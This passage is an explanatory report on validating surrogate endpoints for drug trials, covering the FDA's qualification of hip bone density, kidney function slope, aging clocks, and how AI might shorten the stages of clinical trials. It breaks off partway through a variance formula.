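Other biases make the drugs look worse than they are. Later treatment can hide a survival benefit, as it did with imatinib, and some trials never measured quality of life. Much stronger drugs would probably also beat the historical rate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed companies, insurers and other experts, who named a large effect on the surrogate as a good sign that a drug would later earn full approval, although aducanumab also had a large effect on its surrogate, amyloid.

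## Estimating how long a new surrogate takes to validate

The FDA usually accepts a surrogate for one drug at a time, after private talks with the company. It also runs a public process called qualification. Once the FDA qualifies a marker for a stated use, any company can rely on it for that use. Bone density at the hip is the only surrogate endpoint that has been qualified, and it can now replace fractures as the endpoint in osteoporosis trials. The project that got it qualified, SABRE, took twelve years, even though it didn't have to run a trial.

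### Where the twelve years went

Bone density was about as easy to validate as any candidate surrogate in medicine. Clinics have measured it with low-dose X-ray scans since 1987. In a study of 9,704 older American women, those in the lowest quarter for hip density had about ten times as many hip fractures as those in the highest. Every major osteoporosis trial had recorded both density and fractures, so researchers only had to combine the results.

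| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | SABRE's founders start collecting trial data |
| 2016 | They send the FDA a first letter, under an older version of the process |
| 2018 | They complete the dataset and file a letter of intent under the current process |
| 2022 | The FDA accepts their plan for proving the case |
| November 2023 | They submit the full evidence |
| March 2024 | The FDA promises a decision within ten months |
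| 19 December 2025 | The FDA qualifies hip bone density |

Finding and pooling the data took about five years. Agreeing on a plan with the FDA took four more, and preparing the final submission took at least another year. The FDA's last review took 25 months and ended 11 months after the promised date. The analysis is hard to separate because it ran alongside everything else, but it was probably the quickest part. FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016), which despite its date covers work up to August 2018, shows that the team expected to publish all three main analyses by the end of that year. The main results came out in 2019 and 2020. (FNIH is a charity that supports the US National Institutes of Health, and it managed the project.)

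SABRE's leaders told the Institute for Progress that gathering the data was harder than the science. Some datasets had changed hands in mergers or licensing deals, so the team first had to work out who owned them. Most companies were willing to help, but their lawyers had to agree on terms, and the team couldn't get interim results from trials still under way. The files arrived in different formats, with scans from three makes of machine. The team eventually collected data from about 15 companies, covering 52 trials and more than 160,000 participants, according to *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) from ASBMR, the professional society for bone researchers.

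The project had about $2 million for the whole period, less than 0.5% of the cost of one large fracture trial. Most of the money came from drug companies, and the team also accepted a grant from the National Dairy Council. The founders were academics who did the work alongside teaching and seeing patients. Dennis Black, one of the leaders, thought that hiring more people to handle the data would have saved time.

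The Institute for Progress explains the shortage of money as a public-good problem. Nobody can patent a validated surrogate, and a company that pays for one also helps its competitors. Validation takes so long that the company may have left the field before it benefits. Universities don't fill the gap, because they reward researchers for discovering new markers more than for validating known ones.

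### How well hip density predicts fractures

Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, compared drugs' effects on hip density with their effects on fractures in up to 21 placebo-controlled trials, separately for density measured after one year and after two. The thresholds in the table are surrogate threshold effects, here the smallest gain in hip density over placebo that predicts fewer fractures.

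| Type of fracture | R² at 12 months | R² at 24 months | Threshold at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.4% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 | 3.1% |
| Outside the spine | 0.27 | 0.53 | 2.1% |
| All that cause symptoms | 0.46 | 0.71 | 2.0% |

A drug that raised hip density by 2.5% more than placebo over two years would probably prevent spine fractures, and symptomatic fractures overall, but nobody could confidently predict fewer broken hips. That is a serious gap, because about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Hip fractures were rare in these trials, with 837 in the 24-month analysis, so chance strongly influenced each trial's result. This would lower the R² for hip fractures even if density were an excellent surrogate. The confidence interval for that R² ran from 0.02 to 0.65.

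Vilaca and colleagues cite 0.65 as a common target for R², and two of the four fracture types met it at 24 months. None of the four would have met the 0.8 that the myeloma researchers required of their own marker. The FDA also had estimates of how much of a drug's effect passes through the marker. In FNIH's filing, the share was estimated at 67% for fractures outside the spine, with a range of 40% to 94%. That range is far narrower than the one for cholesterol in the cholestyramine trial.

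It is less clear how far these results apply to new kinds of drug. Of the 22 trials available, 17 tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, found that the association hardly changed when they added drugs that work in other ways. But their main 24-month analysis had only two trials of such drugs, so it could easily have missed a difference. The 12-month analysis had five, including one of romosozumab, which raised hip density by about 6% in a year, far more than any other drug. Its effect on fractures was still within the predicted range.

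### Fluoride, and thirty years of counting fractures

The FDA had good reason to worry about new kinds of drug. In the 1980s many doctors gave fluoride to women with osteoporosis because it made their bones much denser. In a four-year trial published in 1990, Lawrence Riggs and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested it against placebo in 202 women. In the women on fluoride, density rose by 35% in the spine and 12% at the neck of the thigh bone, part of the hip. They had about as many new spine fractures as the women on placebo, but three times as many fractures elsewhere, counting small stress fractures.

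Fluoride replaces part of the bone with a different mineral, which makes it denser but more brittle. A 12% gain in hip bone density would have predicted a large benefit by SABRE's thresholds.

A year later, a trial of another drug, etidronate, found more fractures in one subgroup during the third year of treatment. The drug reduced fractures overall, and the investigators thought the subgroup result was probably due to chance. The Institute for Progress argues that researchers would have ignored the result if fluoride hadn't already made them suspicious of bone density as a surrogate. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that new osteoporosis drugs prevented fractures, so they ran large trials.

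Fluoride therefore delayed the formal acceptance of bone density by about 30 years. But those large trials later provided SABRE's evidence. If regulators had kept approving drugs on scans alone, SABRE would have had far fewer fractures to analyse.

The institute considers fluoride largely irrelevant to modern drugs, which act on the cells that build and remove bone, and says that today's animal tests would catch a similar problem. That seems right for fluoride, since brittle bone breaks easily in a laboratory, but the next misleading drug might fail in a way that animal tests miss. In its filing, SABRE proposed two safeguards for future drugs: animal tests of bone strength and a human trial showing fewer spine fractures. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) argues that a drug with a truly new mechanism may still need more evidence than a scan.

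### What companies can do now

The FDA accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a validated surrogate. Companies can use it in phase 3 trials for women past menopause who have osteoporosis and are at risk of a fracture. The decision doesn't cover men, or younger people whose bones are thin for other reasons.

The Institute for Progress expects trials based on bone mineral density to need 500 to 1,000 people instead of 10,000 or more, finish in under 18 months and cost less than $100 million. *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the size estimate some support. The researchers drew random samples from large past trials and checked whether density in each sample led to the same conclusion as fractures in the full trial. For most of the trials, at least 90% of samples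 with more than 500 people did. The 18-month estimate is too short for the measure that the FDA qualified, which takes 24 months after the last participant joins.

Entera Bio was the first company to benefit. In July 2025, five months before the qualification decision, it announced that the FDA had agreed to a single 24-month trial of its osteoporosis pill, EB613, with hip bone density as the main endpoint (Entera Bio, 2025). In June 2026, it said the FDA had accepted a shorter design with about 750 women and a main result at 12 months. The company plans to start the trial late this year and report in the second half of 2028.

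The 12-month endpoint falls outside the qualified use, so Entera is still relying on a private agreement. Its case is unusually strong because its pill contains the same active ingredient as teriparatide, an injection the FDA approved in 2002. A company with a new kind of drug would probably have to follow the 24-month rule, and might have to do more.

Investors responded quickly. Globes' *Entera Bio raises $275m for Phase III osteoporosis drug trial* (2026) reports that Entera was worth $101 million before it raised $275 million in July, enough to pay for the trial and keep the company running until 2030. Economists would expect this if slow endpoints had been keeping money out of the field, though one company is weak evidence.

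Smaller, shorter trials provide weaker evidence on safety. If 1% of women have a stroke each year, a one-year trial of 750 women would record seven or eight strokes, far too few to detect the increase that ended odanacatib's development. SABRE acknowledged this risk in its filing and suggested larger safety studies after approval.

### A faster case: kidney function

Chronic kidney disease is a second measured case. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. This figure can fall for many years before a patient needs dialysis, so trials that count kidney failure are slow. Researchers proposed instead measuring the slope, the rate at which filtration declines over two or three years.

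The FDA and the National Kidney Foundation held a workshop in 2012 on using smaller losses of kidney function as endpoints. A second workshop in 2018, which included the European regulator, considered the rate of decline, or slope. By 2023 Lesley Inker and colleagues had pooled 66 trials with about 186,000 participants and found a trial-level R² of 0.98 between the three-year slope and the clinical outcome. The European regulator accepted the slope as a validated surrogate that year. The FDA has not qualified the slope, but has accepted slower decline as the basis for full approval of some kidney drugs.

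That is about five years from the second workshop, or eleven from the first. The kidney researchers had advantages over SABRE. They had pooled many trials for earlier work, and regulators had long accepted a large loss of filtration as an endpoint. The marker is also very close to the outcome. Inker's clinical outcome included dialysis, transplants and large falls in filtration. Those falls come from the same blood test as the slope, so part of the 0.98 is due to this overlap.

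Even here, the R² depended on the choice of measure. Some good kidney drugs cause a small early dip in filtration before they slow its decline. When the researchers excluded the first few months to avoid the dip, the R² fell to 0.55.

### The FDA's queue

Few other surrogates are close to qualification. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hurry Up and Wait* that only 5 of the 61 accepted projects in the FDA's programme in July 2025 involved surrogate endpoints. Most of the others concerned safety, diagnosis or a patient's outlook. About half of the 61 had not got past the first of three stages.

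The Institute for Progress also counts five surrogates, including bone density. Two others are versions of liver stiffness, and each sponsor owns the technology that measures it. Those companies can earn back the cost of validation by selling their equipment, which nobody could do with bone density. A fourth surrogate, which its backers submitted in 2019, is a composite endpoint for drugs that suppress the immune system.

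The programme has picked up slightly since. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* reports that the FDA qualified three biomarkers in late 2025, its first since 2018, bringing the total to 11. One is an AI system that helps doctors assess liver biopsies. Its maker, PathAI, had begun the qualification process more than five years earlier. In May 2026 the FDA announced a plan to pool biomarker data itself, starting with signs of kidney damage caused by drugs. That could help with the problem that delayed SABRE by five years, although companies would share data voluntarily.

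A surrogate can gain acceptance without going through qualification. Minimal residual disease in myeloma did so through a vote of the FDA's advisers, and Friends of Cancer Research notes that many biomarkers are accepted through individual drug programmes. These routes can skip some of the paperwork, but they still need trials that measured both the marker and the outcome.

### Two estimates

The first estimate is for a marker that many finished trials have already measured. Collins and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 6 months to review a letter of intent and 14 months to review a plan. Sponsors of surrogates took a median of 47 months to write the plan. Adding the 10 months that the FDA allows itself for the final review gives 77 months, or about six and a half years. If the team first spends five years collecting data, as SABRE did, the total is 11 to 12 years. These medians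 come from few projects, and the 47-month median comes from only four. The kidney slope suggests that about five years is possible when the data are already in one place.

A well-funded team could go faster. It might take one year to get the data and another to analyse them and write everything up. If the FDA met its targets of 3, 6 and 10 months for the three reviews, the whole process would take a little over three and a half years.

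The second estimate is for a new marker whose outcome trials have not yet run, such as intrinsic capacity, a combined measure of older people's physical and mental abilities. HORIZON, the lipoprotein(a) trial, took nearly seven years. Companies will probably wait for one success before testing other classes of drug, so a realistic schedule has two rounds of trials, which would take 14 years. Pooling and review would then add 4 to 12 years, for a total of 18 to 26. The Institute for Progress expects new markers to take several decades, and LDL cholesterol took 33 years.

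On the fastest plausible schedule, trials of several classes of drug would all start together. The companies would agree in advance to share data, and the FDA would approve the plan while the trials were running. If the trials took five to seven years and the final analysis and review took another year and a half, validation would take six and a half to eight and a half years.

| Starting point | At the usual pace | With money, shared data and prompt review |
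|---|---|---|
| Many finished trials have measured the marker | 5 to 12 years | 3 to 4 years |
| The outcome trials have yet to run | 18 to 26 years | 6.5 to 8.5 years |

These estimates are for slow chronic diseases. Validation can be much quicker where patients become seriously ill within months, as in the early HIV trials.

### How much of the delay is a choice?

The Institute for Progress blames SABRE's slow progress on scattered data, too little funding and a slow FDA process, all of which better policy could improve. The evidence almost completely supports this explanation for those twelve years. None of the delay came from waiting for patients to have fractures, and the faster schedule suggests that about eight years were avoidable. The institute accepts that some caution in the final review was reasonable, because a mistake would affect every later drug that used the surrogate. But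 the FDA missed its own deadline by almost a year, and the extra time produced no new evidence from patients.

The argument is weaker for new markers. SABRE could avoid waiting for fractures only because earlier researchers had spent more than two decades recording them. On the fastest schedule for a new marker, outcome trials take about four fifths of the time, and neither a data-sharing law nor a larger FDA budget would shorten those trials much.

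Policy can determine whether those trials run together or one after another, a difference of many years. But running them together requires several effective drugs to be ready for large trials at once, and many diseases don't yet have one. If the first such drugs entered outcome trials in the third year of a ten-year forecast, even the fastest schedule would validate the surrogate around the end of the ten years.

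## Judging a field without an accepted surrogate: aging

Bone density became an accepted surrogate because researchers had already counted fractures in dozens of drug trials. Nobody can do the same for aging yet, because no trial has shown that a drug slows aging in people. Amodei guesses that the boldest item on his list, a human lifespan of about 150 years, may depend most on "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers of human aging", which would let researchers run one trial after another without waiting decades for each result. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, as happened when doctors used fluoride to make bones denser.

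The leading candidates are aging clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age, pace of aging or risk of death from biological data. Before a clock could replace illness and death as a trial's endpoint, researchers would have to show four things:

- The clock predicts who will fall ill or die.
- Its reading changes when people receive treatment.
- People whose reading improves because of a treatment are healthier later.
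- This holds for several different kinds of treatment.

Researchers have good evidence that aging clocks predict death, and some evidence that treatments change the readings. But they know very little about whether a better reading after treatment means better health.

### How a clock is built

DNA carries small chemical tags, called methyl groups, which help control which genes a cell uses. At many sites, the share of DNA copies that carry a tag drifts up or down with age. Researchers turn those drifts into a clock in four steps:

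1. They take blood from hundreds or thousands of people and measure the share of tagged copies at 450,000 or more sites.
2. They choose what the clock should predict, such as each person's age.
3. A computer searches for the weighted sum of sites that predicts it best. The method penalises large weights, so most sites drop out.
4. The researchers check the predictions in people whose data played no part in the search.

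In its simplest form, the clock is that sum:

reading = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Each m is the share of tagged copies at one site, from 0 to 1, and each w is that site's weight. To compare people of different ages, researchers subtract the typical reading for a person's age from that person's own reading. If the typical reading at age 60 is 61, a 60-year-old with a reading of 64 counts as three years older than expected.

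The search keeps any site that improves the prediction. A site might help cause aging, result from it, or merely change alongside it.

| Clock | What it predicts | Sites used |
|---|---|---|
| Hannum | Calendar age | 71 |
| Horvath | Calendar age | 353 |
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, through nine blood measurements | 513 |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, through blood proteins and smoking | 1,030 |
| DunedinPACE | Speed of physical decline | 173 |

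A clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would be useless in medicine, because everyone born on the same day would get the same reading. Only its errors could reflect differences in health. Later clocks therefore have different targets. For PhenoAge, researchers used data on 9,926 Americans to combine age and nine blood measurements into a score for the risk of death. They then trained a methylation model to predict that score. GrimAge uses methylation to estimate the levels of several blood proteins and how much a person has smoked, and combines those estimates with age and sex.

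DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is aging. According to *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), its developers used data from 817 New Zealanders of the same age, whom doctors had examined at 26, 32, 38 and 45. The developers calculated how fast each person had worsened on 19 measures, including lung function, kidney function and gum disease, and combined the results into a single pace of aging. They then trained a model to estimate that pace from one blood sample. A reading of 1 means one year of biological aging per calendar year, and 1.1 means aging 10% faster.

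Those 19 measures include HDL cholesterol, lipoprotein(a), HbA1c and C-reactive protein, all of which have proved unreliable for judging whether a drug protects the heart. DunedinPACE can still describe well how fast someone is declining, but a drug could plausibly improve a patient's score without helping the patient.

### Predicting illness and death

Extensive evidence shows that clocks predict health. *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks* tested how well they predicted 174 diseases and death from any cause in 18,859 people over ten years. Clocks trained on mortality or pace of aging did much better than those trained on calendar age. After adjusting for lifestyle and income, the researchers found 176 clear links between a clock and a disease. In 32 of those cases, adding the clock to the usual risk factors improved predictive accuracy by more than 1%. So the clocks can give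 doctors some new information, though often not much.

Changes in a person's reading can also help predict death. In an Italian study, *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort*, people whose clocks sped up were more likely to die later, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex and the first reading. But the study was observational, and someone's clock may speed up because that person is already becoming ill. A drug that slowed the clock might then have no effect on the illness.

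### The calorie restriction trial

CALERIE was the first randomised trial of long-term calorie restriction in people without obesity. It assigned 220 healthy adults, averaging 38 years old, either to cut their calories by 25% for two years or to eat as usual. The diet group cut its intake by about 12% on average. Waziry and colleagues later ran several clocks on blood samples from 197 participants.

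The pace of aging, as measured by DunedinPACE, slowed by 2% to 3% in the diet group compared with the controls, and by more in people who cut their calories by at least 10%. PhenoAge and GrimAge showed no difference between the groups.

These results can be reconciled. If people age 2% to 3% more slowly for two years, they end up two to three weeks younger than they would have been. PhenoAge and GrimAge estimate how much aging a person has accumulated, and in a trial of this size their margins of error were at least several months, too large to reliably detect a difference of weeks.

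Researchers had also used a third measure, the participants' biological age as estimated from ordinary clinical tests. According to *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans*, it rose by 0.71 years per calendar year in the control group and 0.11 in the diet group. Over two years, that is a gap of about 1.2 years, more than 20 times what DunedinPACE implies. Weight loss quickly improves many clinical tests, so this measure may exaggerate the effect on aging, or DunedinPACE may understate it. Nobody can say which measure came closer because the true effect is unknown.

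Waziry and colleagues estimate from observational studies that a 2% to 3% slower pace of aging could mean up to 10% to 15% fewer deaths. The estimate assumes that slowing the pace with a diet prevents as many deaths as having a slower pace to begin with. CALERIE can't test this assumption because it stopped following participants when the diet ended.

### Sixteen clocks in 51 studies

CALERIE is one trial of one treatment. In *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) built a database, TranslAGE, from 51 studies of drugs, diets, exercise, supplements and medical procedures. They applied the same 16 clocks to every study and compared each participant's blood before and after treatment.

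On average, the treatments lowered the readings by 0.06 standard deviations. For a typical clock that reports age in years, that is about three or four months. Drugs had a larger average effect (0.09) than lifestyle changes (0.04), and supplements had no clear effect. Harmful events such as major surgery raised the readings by 0.14. Of the individual treatments, 19 lowered the readings across the 16 clocks, 5 raised them, and the rest had no clear effect.

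Clocks trained on mortality or pace of aging responded most consistently. DunedinPACE fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one, and clocks trained on calendar age moved up or down with no clear pattern. The clocks also differed in which treatments they responded to. The second version of GrimAge responded to 8 of 14 drugs but only 1 of 15 lifestyle changes, while DunedinPACE responded to 8 of the lifestyle changes and relatively few drugs. A company's choice of clock could therefore affect its result a good deal.

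The clocks changed mostly in people who were ill. In the ten studies of patients with a disease, a version of PhenoAge fell by 0.32 standard deviations, compared with about 0.04 in the 41 studies of healthy people. In healthy people, no clock's average response remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because healthy people are the ones who would take a drug to slow aging.

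Anti-TNF drugs, which reduce inflammation in arthritis and bowel disease, gave the most consistent results of any drugs. Readings on nearly all the newer clocks fell. Sehgal and colleagues find this encouraging because such drugs have also extended the lives of mice, but they acknowledge that some clocks partly track inflammation. A patient with less inflamed joints may get a younger reading for that reason alone.

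The study mainly compared readings before and after treatment, so some changes might have happened without treatment. Several of the researchers work for TruDiagnostic, a company that sells clock tests and supplied some of the data. Even so, the study is the broadest evidence that treatment can change these readings.

### Why some positive results are probably false

Two months later, much of the same team published a warning, *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026). They took three small studies in which a single clock had shown people growing younger, and ran 11 more clocks on each. None of the extra clocks significantly supported the original result. In a study of folic acid and vitamin B12, ten of the 11 moved in the opposite direction. In an eight-week programme of diet, exercise and supplements, even the original result was no longer significant.

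One cause is measurement noise. Two tests of the same person can differ by 0.9 to 2.4 years on the original clocks. Versions rebuilt from broad patterns across 78,464 sites reduce this difference to 0.3 to 0.8 years and are better at detecting real changes.

Another cause is that researchers can choose among many clocks and subgroups. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tries 12 unrelated clocks, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will show significant rejuvenation. Real clocks overlap, so the chance is lower in practice, but it rises if the researcher also looks at subgroups. The vitamin result, for example, came from a subgroup of 14 women with one gene variant.

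The third cause is the mix of cells in the blood. Different kinds of white blood cell have different methylation patterns, so a clock's reading can change when their proportions change, even if no cell has aged. When Borrus and colleagues adjusted for this, the apparent aging after surgery shrank by 77%, and after cancer treatment by 73%. The apparent benefit of two Mediterranean diets shrank by only about a third, and the effect of COVID-19 hardly changed.

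The researchers recommend running many aging clocks, reporting every result and averaging them. They would trust a finding more if low-noise clocks respond, if clocks trained on mortality or the pace of aging respond, and if several clocks move in the same direction. Both Mediterranean diets met these criteria, as did a three-week alcohol treatment programme.

These rules remove noise well, but a result can pass all of them without reflecting a lasting change in aging. The surgery patients' results passed and indicated faster aging, but their second blood sample came only one day after the first, and earlier research had found that clocks recover after this kind of stress. Borrus and colleagues say their criteria don't address whether a change in a clock affects lifespan.

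This is the weakness Amodei's phrase refers to, and fast AI search could make it worse. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 compounds, of which 10 slow aging and 40 only alter the mix of blood cells. If just those 50 lower the clock's reading, four out of five compounds that pass will not slow aging. Adjusting for the mix of blood cells would catch those 40, but a wide enough search might find compounds that change the reading in ways nobody has thought to adjust for.

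### Does a better reading mean better health?

To test whether an aging clock works as a surrogate, researchers need trials that change the clock and also record what happens to people. A few trials come close. *Turning back time* (Johnson and Sinclair, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of how treatments affect clocks. Johnson works for Tally Health, which sells clock tests. In one of the largest studies, 958 older people took a daily multivitamin or a placebo for two years, and the multivitamin lowered a version of the GrimAge clock by 0.21 years.

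Those people were among the 21,442 participants in the COSMOS trial. Howard Sesso and colleagues reported in 2022 that the multivitamin had not clearly reduced cancer, cardiovascular disease or deaths. That doesn't discredit the clock, because the expected effect on deaths was far too small for COSMOS to detect. If each extra year on GrimAge raises the risk of death by about 10%, a common estimate, a fall of 0.21 years predicts only 2% fewer deaths.

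Omega-3 supplements also slowed some aging clocks in a three-year study of 777 older people. They were part of a larger trial of 2,157 participants. Heike Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues reported in 2020 that omega-3 did not clearly improve blood pressure, mobility or memory in the full trial, or reduce fractures or infections.

The weight-loss drug semaglutide is the most encouraging case. In a trial of 84 people with HIV and excess abdominal fat, 32 weeks of treatment lowered GrimAge by about three years and DunedinPACE by 9% compared with placebo. In SELECT, a much larger trial in people with heart disease and excess weight, 4.3% of those on semaglutide died, compared with 5.2% on placebo. The drug has therefore improved clock readings and reduced deaths, but in different patients, and nobody has shown that the change in the clocks explains the lower death rate.

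The clocks perform less well in other cases. Quitting smoking certainly lengthens life, but in TranslAGE it significantly lowered the reading on only one of the newer, low-noise clocks, though the study may have been too small or too short to show more. Rapamycin is among the most reliable drugs for extending the lives of mice, but Johnson and Sinclair found no detectable effect on people's clocks. Either rapamycin doesn't slow human aging at the doses tested, or it does and the clocks don't detect it.

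With so few cases, nobody can calculate a trial-level association for any clock. Norn Group's *Do we have a useful aging clock?*, an essay from a longevity research organisation, points out that no treatment has been shown to extend healthy human life, so there is nothing to check a human clock against. The essay also objects that most clocks use methylation sites with no known link to the outcome, which makes it hard to tell a real benefit from a change in the measurement alone.

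Clock researchers mostly accept that this evidence is missing, but they disagree with the critics about how useful the clocks already are. Waziry and colleagues think DunedinPACE could help identify short treatments worth following for longer, and Sehgal and colleagues want trials to include it alongside GrimAge. That seems sensible, since a false lead at this stage only leads to one more study. Selling a drug to millions of healthy people based on a clock would be much riskier. Moqri (2025), writing about a consortium of clock researchers in *BIOMARKERS OF AGING*, says the field has no consensus even on how to validate these markers.

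Drug companies have not yet taken that risk. The Norn Group found no case of a company running a clinical trial with a clock as its endpoint, although academic teams have often used one in small studies. A company that ran such a trial would have no accepted route to approval. In May 2026, the FDA's chief scientist, Steven Kozlowski, said at the Reagan-Udall Foundation's public meeting *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* that no aging biomarker had become either a validated or a reasonably likely surrogate (transcript).

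### Measuring what older people can do

Kozlowski also said that the FDA had never approved a treatment for aging itself. He suggested that companies aim to reduce frailty or preserve mobility, and measure the results with tests such as walking speed, grip strength and memory. He argued that if a drug improved a molecular marker but not a patient's ability to function, the patient would care about function.

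Such tests have a practical advantage because they can themselves be clinical endpoints. Justin Penzenstadler, another FDA official at the meeting, said such measures need much less validation.

Intrinsic capacity is the most prominent attempt to combine them. It covers movement, thinking, mood, the senses and vitality, which includes strength and energy. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary of the meeting reports that intrinsic capacity falls with age in large population studies and predicts later death and dependence on care, regardless of how many diseases a person has. The US health research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $144 million to PROSPR, a programme in which seven teams are developing such measures and testing drugs. One team is building a score tied to long-term outcomes and a home test kit. Others are working on a more selective relative of rapamycin and a drug originally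 developed for HIV.

Experts convened by ARPA-H, including supporters and sceptics, concluded that intrinsic capacity was not ready to be a surrogate or a universal main endpoint. For now, they preferred to report each ability separately. A single score can hide a trade-off, such as when a drug strengthens people's legs but worsens their memory. Individual tests have problems too. David Glass of the drug company Regeneron criticised the six-minute walk test as noisy and dependent on motivation, and the Norn Group observes that caffeine can improve the result without helping the heart.

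A poorly chosen endpoint can also cause a promising drug to fail in trials. Joan Mannick of Altos Labs described early trials in which low doses of drugs related to rapamycin improved older people's response to flu vaccines and reduced their respiratory infections. A later trial counted respiratory symptoms of any kind, including many unrelated to a confirmed infection, and it failed.

Tests of function work best in people who have begun to decline. In a healthy 50-year-old, strength and memory change so slowly that a one-year trial might show no effect, even if the drug worked. A reliable aging clock would save the most time in that group.

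### A trial that could validate a clock

David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine told the same meeting that death remains the most credible endpoint. He suggested enrolling enough people to compare death rates over a few years, instead of waiting for most participants to die. A rough calculation shows how hard that would be in a trial of an aging drug, even if the drug were excellent.

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Suppose people start a drug at 70, and their risk depends only on their biological age. The table shows how many fewer deaths to expect in total by the end of each period.

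| Effect of the drug | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the pace of aging | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| Stops aging completely | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Makes people 8 years younger at once | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 2% of untreated people died in the first year, a five-year trial would need about 6,000 participants to show that a drug had stopped aging, and more than 21,000 to show that it had halved the pace. Amodei's argument that strong drugs need only short trials therefore works for a drug that reverses aging, but much less well for one that slows it. A reliable aging clock would be very useful, since DunedinPACE could in principle detect a halved pace in a few dozen people within a year.

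Validating an aging clock still requires waiting at least once for people to fall ill or die. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, think a surrogate for aging is unlikely to emerge until a randomised trial has shown that some treatment helps. In their survey of specialists, 94% agreed that no single biomarker could establish whether a treatment had slowed aging.

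The best-developed plan for such a trial is TAME, which would test the old diabetes drug metformin. It would follow 3,000 people for five years and count deaths, strokes, heart failure, dementia, most cancers and serious heart disease as one combined outcome. A trial of that size could detect a 20% reduction in the outcome's rate. By the standard in the table that is a very large effect, so metformin would probably have to act on some of these diseases directly to achieve it. Investigators discussed the plan with the FDA in 2015, but the Norn Group reports that they still haven't raised the money to run it.

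To test a clock in the same trial, researchers would take blood before treatment and again a year later. They would specify the clock and the correction for blood cells in advance, then estimate how much of the drug's benefit the change in the clock explained. Estimating this share takes more data than proving the benefit. By Freedman and colleagues' rule, a trial of a drug with a 20% effect would need about 1,300 events, or roughly 6,100 people followed for five years. With two years to recruit and one to analyse the results, the trial would take about eight years.

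A good result would support using the clock as a surrogate for metformin and similar drugs. Validating it for other kinds of treatment would take perhaps ten trials of TAME's size, with 30,000 people in total. Running those trials at the same time would require ten promising treatments.

The Norn Group proposes a different order, starting with clocks that work in both mice and people. Researchers already know several ways to lengthen a mouse's life, so they could find out within a few years which clocks respond correctly. The group thinks this would take years instead of decades, though it accepts that the FDA would still want at least a couple of human trials. The approach could rule out bad clocks cheaply, but as with drugs, success in mice may not carry over to people.

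Stored blood from finished trials might give the earliest answer in humans because the deaths have already happened, including 833 in SELECT. However, the patients were already ill, and few of the trials set out to study lifespan. If SELECT's organisers kept suitable samples from before and during treatment, researchers could run every existing clock on them and test whether changes in the readings explain any of semaglutide's effect on survival.

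## Sorting the delays AI can shorten from those it cannot

A trial that could test an aging clock would need about two years for recruitment, five years of waiting for people to fall ill or die, and one year for analysis. AI could speed up some of these stages much more than others. Regulation also delays drug companies, for instance when they need permission to start a trial. Any estimate of the time AI could save therefore needs separate figures for paperwork, running the trial, regulation, and the time biology takes.

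In a slow disease, most of a trial can be spent following patients. The lipoprotein(a) trial, HORIZON, took nearly seven years, with a median follow-up of 4.7 years. If Novartis had recruited all 8,350 patients on the first day and analysed the results overnight, it would have saved a little over two years. To save more time, it would have needed more patients.

### Analysis and paperwork

Merck and the consultancy McKinsey said in 2025 that generative AI had cut the work on a first draft of a clinical study report, which presents a trial's results to regulators, from about 180 hours to 80. That doesn't show that any drug reached patients sooner. Even if AI eliminated the regulator's review, which averages 1.3 years, a successful drug would still spend about nine years in trials.

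The FDA is also trying to see results earlier. In April 2026 it announced that it had begun receiving data from an AstraZeneca lymphoma trial that was still running. The agency and the company agree beforehand which signs of benefit or harm to report. Amgen is running a second test case in lung cancer, and the FDA planned to choose more trials for a pilot in August.

The larger aim is to remove the pause between phases, when companies analyse one trial and plan the next. Phases 1 and 2 together last almost six years on average, but the studies take up less than half of that time, so continuous trials could save some of the rest.

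Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, question whether slow data are the main problem. As lawyers who advise drug companies, they have often seen unchecked data mislead. They also warn that repeated looks at the data could produce false results. Researchers who test a useless drug once have a 5% chance of finding a significant difference, but the chance rises to about 19% if they run the same test ten times as the data build up. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look.

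### Running the trial

The best evidence that AI speeds up recruitment comes from a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, which Ozan Unlu and colleagues reported in 2025. They divided 4,476 possible participants in a heart failure study into two groups. Staff screened one group's medical records by hand and the other's with help from a language model. The study enrolled 35 people from the AI group and 19 from the other. Those numbers are small, but if AI doubled the speed of recruitment everywhere, the eight-year aging trial would take seven years.

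AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would fare without the new drug, using only information from before treatment. Researchers then adjust both groups' results for these predictions. This removes some of the variation between patients, so the drug's effect is easier to see. When the outcome is a score, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately:

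Var = σ²(1 − r²)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

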